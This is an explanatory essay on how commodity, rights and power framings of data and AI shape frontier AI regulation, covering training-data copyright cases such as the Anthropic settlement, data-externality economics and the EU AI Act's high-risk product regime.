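# Commodity, Rights or Power: How the Framing of Data and AI Shapes the Regulation of Frontier AI

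## What is a framing, and why does it change the law?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write text, produce software and analyse images, among many other tasks, and only a few companies can afford to build them. They learn from very large amounts of data, much of it created by people who never dealt with the companies. Governments do not agree on what to call these models. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, lists three names: "dual-use foundation models" in a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked), "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" in the European Union's AI Act, and "frontier models" among researchers, companies and some legislators. The names overlap but do not mean the same thing, and each carries associations. "Dual-use" comes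 from export control, the licensing of goods with both civilian and military uses. "Systemic risk" is familiar from the supervision of banks.

Lawmakers can frame data and AI as goods that people own and sell, as matters on which people hold rights, or as sources of power over others. The framing they choose determines much of what a law can and cannot do.

### Framing and legal classification

The usual definition of framing comes from communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them easier to notice and remember, so as to promote a certain view of the problem, its causes, its moral character and its remedy. Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American news. Journalists identified foreign civil wars as problems, blamed them on communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American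 support for the other side.

Frames also shape debate through what they leave out. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two responses to Iraq, which were war now or sanctions now with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame. Journalists did not think it newsworthy, few people took it up, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it.

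A framing changes the law when a legislature or court adopts it as a legal classification, because the existing rules for that kind of thing then apply, even to people who reject the framing. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, puts legal definitions at the most specific end of a range that begins with loose metaphors. Copyright litigation over image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney shows how a metaphor can become a legal classification. The plaintiffs call these models collage tools that hold compressed copies of the training images. Critics reply that the models store no such copies and are more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a work. Training looks like copying on a vast scale if judges accept the collage comparison, but if they accept the inspector comparison, copyright law either does not cover training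 or permits it as fair use.

Stretching an old category takes less work than writing a new statute, and it lets a court decide a case without reopening first principles. But it can leave one thing with several legal identities. In the United States, Bitcoin is property for federal tax purposes and a commodity for the agency that oversees commodity trading, while digital assets that meet the test for an investment contract are securities as well. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) use this history as a warning about AI, where they think lawmakers have fallen into an "analogy trap".

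*Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues that lawmakers must settle what AI is before they regulate it, because the EU's risk tiers sort systems by what they do and leave open what kind of entity they are. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) acknowledges that current AI systems strain tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, which developed when no object behaved so much like a person. But it suggests that new rules written for generative AI may be adequate while the law still classes the systems as objects, at least for now. If so, lawmakers can fix a good deal without changing the category.

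### Four questions to put to any law

A framing can affect whether an injury becomes a legal case. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides that process into three steps. The injured person must first see that something harmful has happened (naming), then hold someone at fault for it (blaming), then ask that party for a remedy (claiming). Shipyard workers who had installed asbestos insulation for ten years took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became the basis of a claim for compensation only when they came to see their breathing as a problem, and blaming began when they held the employer or the manufacturer responsible. Most injuries drop out of this process early. Felstiner and colleagues suspect that the amount of disputing in a society depends more on what people perceive as an injury than on any later decision.

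They studied people's perceptions rather than statutes, but the sequence still applies, because a statute also defines which injuries it recognises and whom an injured person may blame. Combined with Entman's list, the sequence gives four questions: who holds the claim, what counts as harm, who must answer for it, and what the remedy is.

Suppose a woman has written for years on a public forum about living with epilepsy, and a company collects her posts, along with billions of other pages, to train a model.

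Under the commodity framing, her posts are a good. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, uses "propertarian" for reforms that would give people a property right in data about themselves or a wage for producing it. The woman holds the claim as owner or worker, the harm is that the company took something valuable without paying, and the remedy is for the company to pay her. The same framing covers the finished AI system when the law treats it as a product. A buyer or an injured user then holds the claim, the harm is a defect, and the remedy is a recall or compensation from the manufacturer.

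The rights framing treats data about the woman as an extension of her, and she cannot sell or sign away some of her claims over it. Viljoen contrasts this "person-like" view of data with an "object-like" one. The woman is harmed when someone uses facts about her illness without her consent or another lawful ground, or makes a decision about her that she cannot contest. Whoever processes the data or makes the decision must answer to her. She can ask to see the data, have it corrected or erased, or object to its use. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the leading example of a law that grants such rights.

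Power is the capacity to decide matters for other people or to set the conditions under which they choose. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, applies the idea to computer systems that people use to determine what others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. Suppose an insurer uses the trained model to guess from applicants' letters which of them have epilepsy. The woman on the forum has lost nothing, and the applicants never posted anything. Under the power framing, the harm is one group's control over another group's options, so the claim belongs to everyone exposed to that control, or to a public body acting for them. Those who set the terms are responsible for the harm, and the remedy is to limit what they may do or to give others a share in deciding it. Scholars disagree about who sets the terms. Lazar describes systems through which someone exercises power,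 whereas Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues regard some advanced systems as centres of power in their own right.

| | Commodity | Rights | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the claim? | Owner, buyer or injured user | The person whom the data or decision concerns | Affected groups, or a public body for them |
| What counts as harm? | Unpaid use; a defect | Loss of privacy, dignity or autonomy | Unchecked control over people's options |
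| Who must answer? | Taker, seller or manufacturer | Whoever processes the data or decides | Whoever sets the terms |
| What is the remedy? | Payment, recall | Access, correction, erasure, objection | Limits on conduct; shared or public control |

### From data to model to product

A framing has to apply to something, and making a frontier model involves several things it could apply to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides this process into six stages, which overlap in practice.

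Developers first collect and clean an immense number of examples from across the internet. This takes a lot of human labour, and developers can filter out private, copyrighted or dangerous material at this stage. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, called weights. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing power while they answer.

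The result is a model, which still needs work to become a product. In the fourth stage, developers combine one or more models with other software to make a system. For example, ChatGPT is a system that combines models such as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, with a chat interface, web access and other components. The fifth stage is release, when a developer may publish the model's weights for anyone to download, or keep them and sell access through an interface. At this point a second party, the deployer, often starts using the system on or for other people. For instance, a shop might build a customer-service chatbot on another company's system. In the last stage, developers monitor the system in use and update it.

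Building a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which is one reason so few firms do it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) counted five to ten in the United States.

A law can regulate the data, the model, the system in use or the firm, and it can fail if it targets the wrong one. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, targeted models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. A later amendment added a minimum of $100 million in computing costs. The month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics because it used more computation on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. They propose regulating the firm instead, using a trigger such as annual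 spending on AI research, so that the rules apply to the developer whatever it trains next.

Lawmakers can regulate the same object under different framings. They could regulate a firm because it sells products, because it handles personal data, or because it has grown too powerful, and they would write different duties in each case.

### Accountability and regulatory gaps

Supporters of all three framings promise to make AI companies accountable, so comparing their promises requires a clear definition of accountability. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public bodies in mind, but the test works for companies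 too. A developer that voluntarily publishes a safety report is transparent but not yet accountable, because nobody could have required the report and nobody in particular has the job of judging it. Market pressure also fails the test, because a customer who cancels a subscription reduces the company's revenue but was never owed an explanation.

Each framing points to a different forum. Under the commodity framing, owners and buyers go to court over a loss. Under the rights framing, data subjects (the people whom personal data is about) may also complain to a data protection authority. The natural forum for the power framing is a legislature or a regulator with authority over the whole practice.

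A regulatory gap is a harm or decision that no rule in force covers, or one that a rule covers but nobody is entitled and able to act on. Gaps of the first kind often come from how a law defines what it covers. *Mind The Gap* (2026) examines laws on agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and act with software tools, and finds definitions that are both too broad and too narrow. Rules aimed at a system's apparent "reasoning" burden any developer who describes outputs in terms of thinking, but they miss the engineering decisions that create most of the risk, such as which tools and data the system can access.

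The insurance applicants are an example of the second kind. Even with a right to contest the decision, an applicant who does not know that a model guessed at an illness cannot name the injury, let alone blame anyone for it. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that cheaper courts and legal aid mostly help people who have already recognised their injury, and so may widen the inequality they are meant to reduce.

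### Several framings in one law

Most laws written specifically for frontier AI rely on a fourth framing, catastrophic risk, which treats the models chiefly as a hazard that could cause mass casualties or very large losses. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is an early statement of this framing, in terms of public safety. SB 1047 illustrates the framing's answers to the four questions. The bill addressed "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. It required developers to have a safety plan and take reasonable care, and it allowed the state's attorney general to sue for damages. It gave no remedy to a person whom a model had defamed or refused a loan.

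Few statutes use only one framing. The GDPR gives individuals rights of access, correction and erasure, but it also places duties on companies that apply regardless of what any individual chooses. For example, a company needs a lawful basis for all processing, and consent is only one of six. The regulation's full title names both the protection of people and the free movement of their data, which pairs privacy with trade. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues find three models of AI in the EU's AI Act: a product that must pass a conformity assessment, infrastructure whose risk depends on where it is used, and an intermediary that owes users information.

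They count this mixture as a fault because it produces overlapping and often contradictory regimes. The review of analogies in *AI is Like…* gives some support to a more relaxed view. It holds that an analogy cannot be strictly wrong, only more or less suitable for a given purpose, and several analogies may be useful in a law with several purposes.

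## What follows from treating data as a commodity?

Sellers have to be able to withhold what they sell. A farmer can withhold wheat, and property law helps if someone takes it anyway. Data is harder to withhold because anyone who obtains it can copy it at almost no cost, and neither US nor EU law gives anyone a general title to data. The European Commission floated an ownership-like right for producers of machine data in 2017 but then dropped the idea. People and companies who trade in data therefore rely on partial substitutes for ownership, and who gets the money depends on which substitute they use.

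### Ways of making data tradable

Some reformers would make people the owners of data about themselves. Kenneth Laudon, a scholar of information systems, proposed in 1996 a national market in which people would deposit their information in accounts and earn a fee when companies used it. In *Radical Markets* (2018), Eric Posner and Glen Weyl propose treating data as labour instead. They argue that people who write posts, tag photographs and correct translations do work that the AI industry needs, but receive free services instead of wages because a few large companies buy the data and the people who supply it are not organised. They want data unions that could bargain over pay and call strikes.

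Under these proposals, the woman who wrote about her epilepsy could charge for different things. If she were treated as the owner of her data, she could charge for the fact of her diagnosis, whoever recorded it. If she were treated as a worker who produces data, she could charge for writing the posts, but a pharmacy that inferred the illness from her purchases would owe her little, since she did no work to produce that inference.

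Copyright already gives people ownership of some data, though it covers original expression and not facts. A copyright owner can license a text for AI training, just as they can for translation. For forum posts, the platform usually collects the fee. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts but grant the company a broad licence when they sign up. In its 2024 stock-market filing, Reddit disclosed data licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, of which users have no contractual share.

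Where copyright does not apply, companies protect data with trade secrecy and contracts. Rowe (2024), in *Private Law in Unregulated Spaces*, examines the data from pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The manufacturer holds the rights in the software and in the data that the patient's heart generates, and it decides who sees them. Reports go to the doctor or hospital. The patient can get the data only at an office visit, and no US regulation requires the manufacturer to give more. Rowe describes this combination of intellectual property and contracts as "property squared". Zoning rules and public registries constrain landowners, but contractual control over data has no comparable limits. The contracts also tend to disclaim liability for harm that the data or its processing causes, so the company controls the data while bearing little responsibility for it. Rowe takes no position on where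 public law should intervene.

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown University, argues in *Between Truth and Power* (2019) that companies can control data without legally owning it. They treat data about people as raw material that belongs to nobody and that anyone may collect. They then use secrecy, terms of service and technical barriers to keep others from what they have collected, which makes it de facto property. Katharina Pistor, another legal scholar, regards this control as a form of power rather than ownership. If Cohen is right, data will be traded even where a legislature declines to create property rights in it, and whoever holds the data will set the terms.

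### Degrees of commodification

Debates about whether data is a commodity often get stuck on a yes-or-no answer. *Conceptualizing Data Commodification* (Ducuing, 2025) instead proposes a spectrum from complete commodification to complete non-commodification. It criticizes writers for seldom explaining what would make data a commodity or stop it from being one, and fierce opponents for using the word mainly to shame arrangements they dislike.

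The idea comes from *Contested Commodities* (1996) by the property theorist Margaret Radin, who wrote about sex, babies and body parts. People sell these things, but many think nobody should, or that sales should be restricted. Radin looked for four signs of commodification: people treat the thing as an object separate from persons, as interchangeable with others of its kind, as comparable with other goods on a single scale, and as having a price. A thing can show only some of these signs. Work is a middle case, because people sell their time but the law limits hours and dangers and sets a minimum wage.

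Data fits Radin's signs poorly. It has no standard unit like a barrel or a tonne, and a medical record that is valuable to one buyer may be useless to another. Ducuing therefore replaces the signs with four indicia of data commodification, which another part of the same book, *EU Data Legislation and Data Commodification*, summarises. They concern the resource or object at stake, the relevant actors, the framework for their dealings, and the values involved.

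A proposal about hospital records leans towards commodification if it treats the records as a stock of data, with hospitals as suppliers, drug companies as buyers, contracts governing their dealings, and economic growth as the aim. It leans the other way if it is concerned with a patient's care, counts patients and nurses among the actors, relies on the duty of confidence, and puts health first. Either version may involve payment.

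Ducuing sorts proposals for governing data along this spectrum and finds two well-developed groups, one favouring efficient data markets and the other fair ones. Ducuing considers the writing on data commons, in which a community governs a shared resource, immature and scattered, but it raises the question of whether data is the right thing to regulate at all, which both market groups skip. The last cluster, "societal data governance", is still emerging and treats commodification as a central defect of data capitalism.

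The EU's two main statutes on data sharing did not create ownership of data, but both fall on the market side of the spectrum. The Data Governance Act (2022) regulates intermediaries that connect data holders with data users. An intermediary must stay neutral and may not use the data for its own purposes. The act also restricts exclusive deals over protected public-sector data and sets up a scheme for people to donate data for the general interest, which takes some data out of trade.

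The Data Act (2023) covers connected products such as cars, farm machinery and medical devices. Users can obtain the data their product generates and tell the manufacturer to pass it to another company, which may have to pay reasonable compensation. The manufacturer needs a contract with the user to use the non-personal data itself. A pacemaker patient in Europe therefore has a claim to the device's data, which the American patient in Rowe's example lacks.

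Under Ducuing's indicia, both acts have data as their object, holders, users and recipients as their actors, and contract as their main framework. The limits on contract terms and the neutrality duties reflect values besides price, so both acts are closer to the fair market than to the efficient one. The rules do little for the woman on the forum, because her posts are not the output of a connected product and she has no commercial relationship with the developer that copied them.

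### The Anthropic settlement

Her best hope under the commodity framing would be copyright, and the case behind the largest payment so far shows what a claimant needs. In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for using their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a language model on books was fair use, the exception in US copyright law that allows some uses without permission. He also excused the scanning of millions of print books that Anthropic had bought. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than 7 million copies from the pirate libraries LibGen and PiLiMi, and Alsup ruled against it for keeping them in a permanent central library. He did not decide whether piracy purely for training could be fair use, as Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026)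 explains.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims before trial. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement site, the first payments were scheduled for late November. In Infobae's *Anthropic inicia el pago de USD 1.500 millones a escritores tras demanda* (2026), the novelist Courtney Milan puts the first instalment at about $2,200 per work, roughly 70% of the expected total of $3,000. The rightsholders in each work share the payment. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. It gets no licence for future training, and the authors keep any claims over what its models produce.

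Most of the writing that Anthropic downloaded earned no payment under the settlement. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* lists the conditions, which about 500,000 titles met. A book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number, and it had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. It also had to be registered either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication, because US law awards damages set by the court, without proof of actual loss, only for works registered in time.

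By May 2026, claimants had come forward for 447,576 works, which Writer Beware's *Has the Anthropic Settlement Changed Everything?* puts at about 7% of what Anthropic pirated. The share of distinct books is probably higher, because the 7 million pirated copies include duplicates. Many authors are still left out, some because a publisher neglected the paperwork. Macmillan offered to compensate its own authors in full.

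Even for books that qualified, payment depended on who owned the rights rather than who wrote the book. Trade and university press authors split the award equally with their publishers by default, while textbook authors' shares depended on their contracts. Vigdor reports in *Authors wrangle with publishers over $1.9 billion Anthropic AI settlement* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars) that some authors accused publishers of trying to deny them part of the payment. Writers of *Dungeons & Dragons* novels had no claim because the publisher, Wizards of the Coast, owned the copyright. They will be paid only because the company chose to give up its share, according to Wargamer's *Wizards of the Coast shares AI copyright settlement money with D&D's authors* (2026).

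The woman on the forum has no ISBN and almost certainly no copyright registration. Even if she had both, the ruling would not help her, because the settlement paid for piracy and Alsup had found that training on lawfully acquired text was legal. An author whose book Anthropic bought and scanned received at most the royalty on one copy.

Some authors objected that the $1.5 billion settlement was too small. Judge Araceli Martinez-Olguin overruled them because they had not weighed the risks of a trial realistically, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. Damages at trial could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, but the authors could also have lost. Anthropic reported that more than 91% of the authors and publishers covered had filed claims. About 350 authors opted out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge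 approves Anthropic's $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026), and some hope to win more in their own lawsuits. Infobae puts the proceeds of Anthropic's stock-market listing at about $93.5 billion, more than sixty times the settlement.

### Training-data law in the United States and the EU

Alsup's ruling on training applies only to the three named authors, because he certified the class for piracy alone. Two days later, in a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but on the ground that the thirteen authors suing had produced no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He added that copying books for training will often be illegal and that companies will generally need to pay. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) sets out these rulings and finds no clear US answer on AI training as of November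 2026. OpenAI asked a New York court in September to declare its training fair use, and the case was still pending.

On 29 September 2026, in the first appellate ruling on AI training, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the start-up ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw headnotes was not fair use. Thomson Reuters had refused to license material from Westlaw, its legal research service, and ROSS used 2,243 of the headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, to train a competing search tool. The judges distinguished this tool, which returned existing passages from court opinions, from generative AI. Part of their reasoning could still matter to generative AI companies because, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026), they counted harm to a potential market for licensing text as training data.

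That reasoning is somewhat circular. Whether a copyright owner can demand payment depends partly on whether a market for such payments exists or is developing, and every licence a developer signs is evidence that it does. Large publishers and platforms can create that evidence but someone who posts on a forum cannot, so if courts adopt this approach widely, it will probably strengthen the claims of those who already sell licences.

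The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. For work published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. Research organisations and museums may mine even reserved works for scientific research. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations and to publish a summary of their training content.

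A European author can therefore withhold a work, which gives the author something to bargain with. But developers may use works by default, so an author who never learned of the right to reserve a work can neither refuse its use nor charge for it. The mining exception may also not cover models that can reproduce their training data. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics a model had memorised were copies inside the model and that the exception did not cover them. This reasoning is close to the collage comparison that the plaintiffs made in the American image-generator cases.

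### When one person's sale exposes another

Selling personal data can expose people who sold nothing, because data about one person reveals something about people like them. Economists call this a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows how it lowers the price of data and can make a market harmful even when every seller consents.

A simplified version of their example has two people, Ana and Ben, and a platform that wants to estimate a trait of each, such as the risk of an illness. Before the platform has any data, its uncertainty about each trait, measured as variance, is 1. The correlation between the traits is 0.8. If the platform learns one trait exactly, its uncertainty about the other falls by the square of the correlation, 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Ana and Ben each value complete privacy at 1, and the platform values complete information about each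 of them at 0.5. Since privacy is worth more to them than the information is to the platform, the best outcome is no trade.

If Ana sells, the platform already has 0.64 of what there is to know about Ben. Refusing would protect only the remaining 0.36, so he will sell for that. Ana is in the same position if Ben sells, so the platform can buy from both at 0.36 each.

| | Neither sells | Only Ana sells, at 1.00 | Both sell, at 0.36 each |
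|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information to platform | 0 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Platform pays | 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Privacy lost by Ana and Ben together | 0 | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Platform's net gain | 0 | −0.18 | 0.28 |
| Ana and Ben's net gain together | 0 | −0.64 | −1.28 |
| Total | 0 | −0.82 | −1.00 |

When Ana and Ben both sell their data, the platform gains 1.0 and pays 0.72, while they lose privacy worth 2.0. Each consented at a price that covered the harm their own sale did to them, but not the harm it did to the other person.

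The same offer of 0.36 also has a stable outcome in which neither sells. If Ana expects Ben to refuse, she would lose the full 1 of privacy by selling, so she refuses too, and Ben reasons the same way. At any common price between 0.36 and 1, each one's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Acemoglu and colleagues reach a single equilibrium, in which both sell, because in their model the platform sets prices first and gets the outcome it prefers among those that are stable at its prices. To guarantee that both Ana and Ben sell, the platform would have to pay one of them 1.0 to sell regardless and the other 0.36, a total of 1.36, which is more than the information is worth to it. If Ana and Ben could make a binding agreement, they would agree to refuse.

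In the full model, the data people share is a noisy signal of the trait. With the same values, the platform pays each person about 0.28 and its profit falls to about 0.04, but both people still sell.

The problem is harder to escape when people value privacy differently. In the example that opens *Too Much Data*, one user values privacy at half of what the information is worth to the platform and always sells. The other user may care a great deal about privacy, but once the first has sold, refusing protects little. The total loss grows without limit as the second user values privacy more. The insurance applicants in the earlier example are in the second user's position, since no contract offered them a price or a chance to refuse.

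Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the data market works well if people who value privacy highly have traits uncorrelated with everyone else's. Otherwise it typically does not, and in some cases closing it would leave people better off overall. In their example of two communities of ten people, one of which cares more about privacy than the other, a fairly weak correlation between the communities is enough to make the market's total benefit negative. Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and may make it worse.

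Taxes set separately for each person would produce the best outcome, but the economists consider them impractical. A uniform tax helps under some conditions. They propose a mediator who transforms each person's data before the platform receives it, removing what it reveals about others. Anonymisation would not do this, because it hides who shared the data but leaves the patterns in it intact. The mediator preserves the market, but someone would have to build the service and make platforms use it.

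These results come from a model, and nobody has measured the privacy values in it. The model also counts the platform's revenue as a benefit to society, and the economists note that the case against the market gets stronger without that assumption. The larger limitation for frontier AI is that the model describes a firm trying to predict particular people. That describes an insurer or advertiser using a trained system well, but it is less suited to pre-training, where the developer mostly wants general patterns of language and reasoning. Viljoen extends the worry beyond property, arguing that rights people exercise individually cannot deal with effects on a whole population either.

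### The defence of markets, and the problem of exclusive title

Defenders of data markets can accept much of this. Many economists read people's willingness to hand over data for little or nothing as evidence that they do not value privacy much. In the model, a low price does not prove this, but selling is efficient when people do value their privacy at less than the information is worth. The example of Ana and Ben also gives some support to Posner and Weyl. They lose because they deal with the platform separately, and a union that bargained for both could hold out. But a data union that negotiates for one group of patients still exposes the patients outside it, and it has a reason to sell if its members are paid while outsiders bear part of the harm.

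Bargaining power matters for training data too, because one person's posts add almost nothing to a model that learns from billions of pages. A developer negotiating with that person alone would offer close to nothing. The Anthropic award came to about $3,000 per book because US law sets damages per work and a class could claim them together. The amount had little to do with what any single book contributed to Claude.

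The argument for paying creators is simpler. Developers earn money from models trained on writing, and those models might reduce the income writers depend on. Copyright law already exists, copyright owners know how to license their work, and a court can order payment without waiting for a new regulator. Bartz called the settlement a first step towards accountability. By Bovens's definition, it provided only partial accountability, because the trial that would have required Anthropic to answer for the piracy never took place.

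The externality objection also has less force here than for personal data, because one novelist's book reveals little about another novelist. But Chhabria's concern about flooded markets raises a related problem. If a developer can license enough romance novels from willing authors to train a model that produces them, the authors who refused also lose sales, and they receive no fee.

Other critics doubt that exclusive title suits data. Data is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. A hundred laboratories can study the same set of heart recordings, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. Exclusive title therefore keeps out people who could have used the data without leaving less for the owner. Scholz (2020) rejects the comparison with oil as a guide to policy, since a resource can be central to an economy without needing the same legal structure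 as oil.

The law grants exclusive rights in some non-rival things, including novels and inventions, and the usual justification is that few people would produce them without the prospect of payment. That justification works for novels but works badly for heart recordings, because a pacemaker produces them whether or not anyone can sell them.

Non-rivalry does not settle who should hold any property rights in data. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, presents a model in which consumer ownership comes close to the best outcome. Firms that own data may hoard it for fear of helping a competitor, while people who own data about themselves can sell it to several firms and still weigh their own privacy. The disagreement with Acemoglu and colleagues depends on whether one person's data reveals much about others. If it does, selling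 it also reduces other people's privacy, and stronger property rights would make the sale easier but no less harmful to them.

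## What follows from treating AI systems as products?

Under the commodity framing, a finished AI system is a product. Product safety regulation sets conditions that a product must meet before anyone sells it, and product liability makes manufacturers compensate people injured by defective products. The EU applies both to AI, through the AI Act of 2024 and a new Product Liability Directive. The United States has no general safety regime for AI products, so American claimants rely mostly on liability and often must first persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product.

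### The high-risk regime step by step

The core of the AI Act comes from EU rules for toys, lifts and medical devices. Under these, a manufacturer checks its product against legal requirements, attaches the CE mark and may then sell it in every member state, while national authorities watch for dangerous goods. Kaminski and Selbst (2025) explain in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* how the Act adapts this scheme to software. The insurer that guesses at epilepsy from applicants' letters is a useful example because the Act lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance as a high-risk use. Suppose a software company built the tool and sold it to the insurer.

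The company must first determine its tool's risk tier. The Act bans a short list of practices, such as social scoring and inferring emotions at work or school. It regulates high-risk uses in detail and leaves most others to voluntary codes, although chatbot providers, for example, must ensure people are told that they are dealing with an AI system. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose falls under Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration, and courts and elections. The insurance tool comes under essential services.

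A provider (the Act's term for a developer) can decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for instance because it only prepares a file for a human decision. The provider must document and register that judgement, but no authority reviews it before the system goes on sale. The Act denies this exemption to any system that profiles people, so the software company cannot use it.

The company then has to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. It must run a risk management process that identifies foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduces them to an "acceptable" level. Its training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people insurers will use the tool on. It must also keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging, and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and security.

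The company must give the insurer instructions that state the tool's accuracy and limitations, and must design the tool so that people can oversee it. The insurer must follow those instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the tool, but the company largely decides how much oversight it needs. In earlier work on the draft Act, Kaminski and two co-authors objected that nobody is really responsible for the human and the machine as a whole.

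Before selling the tool, the company carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system, its documentation and the company's quality management meet the requirements. The type of system determines who does the check.

| Type of high-risk system | Who checks it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it follows published standards; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
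| Other listed uses, such as hiring, credit and insurance | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product names, often an outside body | 2 August 2028 |

The company can therefore certify its own insurance tool. Once the tool is on the market, the company must monitor it, and if it learns of a risk, it must investigate and inform the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The authority can inspect documents and training data, order corrections, and withdraw or recall the tool. Fines reach €15 million or 3% of annual revenue, whichever is higher, for breaches of the main duties and €35 million or 7% for banned practices, but none of this money goes to applicants.

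The insurer must also monitor the tool, keep its logs (usually for at least six months), and tell applicants when a high-risk system has been used in a decision about them. Applicants can then complain to the market surveillance authority, which handles the complaint as part of its ordinary work.

This scheme fits frontier models poorly because they have no single purpose, and the Act puts general-purpose models under separate rules that don't require a conformity assessment. A company that adapts a general-purpose system for insurance pricing becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must help that company comply, unless the developer has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore be enough to avoid this duty, but a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must still agree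 in writing on what information it will provide.

### Privately written standards

An engineer can't tell what to build from words like "acceptable" and "appropriate". The detail is meant to come from technical standards, which the European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the Act accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law. Following a standard is voluntary, but Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the rules in practice, because companies mainly want certainty.

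They call the result a "legal exoskeleton" because binding law and large fines surround soft, delegated content. If the standards are vague or lenient, so is the law in practice. They also think the arrangement lets foreign governments and companies influence European rules, because European drafters must take account of international standards, which the United States and China are both trying to shape.

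The AI Act is the first law to use CE marks and harmonised standards to certify compliance with fundamental rights, according to Gornet and Maxwell's *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024). Toy safety rules limit chemicals and physical properties that a laboratory can measure, but the IACL-AIDC Blog's *The EU AI Act* finds almost no clearly quantified criteria in the Act. The European consumer organisation BEUC recommends in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU law bar the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values.

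Public institutions have some checks on the drafters. The Commission can reject a standard that neglects fundamental rights and write its own specifications, though Kaminski and Selbst doubt that it will reject standards on rights grounds as readily as a court would, since it is not a human rights body. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest requires access to them. However, *Uncertainty in EU standardisation threatens product legislation* (2025), from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), reports concern about how standards bodies will pay for their work under open access.

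The standards are also late. A timeline from the Council of the EU puts the original deadline at April 2025, which the Commission later moved to August 2026. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that they could skip the final formal vote on a draft if the public enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. Drafters leave members' comments from such an enquiry for the next version of the standard, so a provider may rely on a text with known problems.

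The quality management standard took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The risk management standard, which deals most directly with harm to rights, was still a draft open for comment in May, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

### The 2026 amendment

These delays led to a change in the law. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. Days before the first date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The main reasons it gives are that standards and guidance were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

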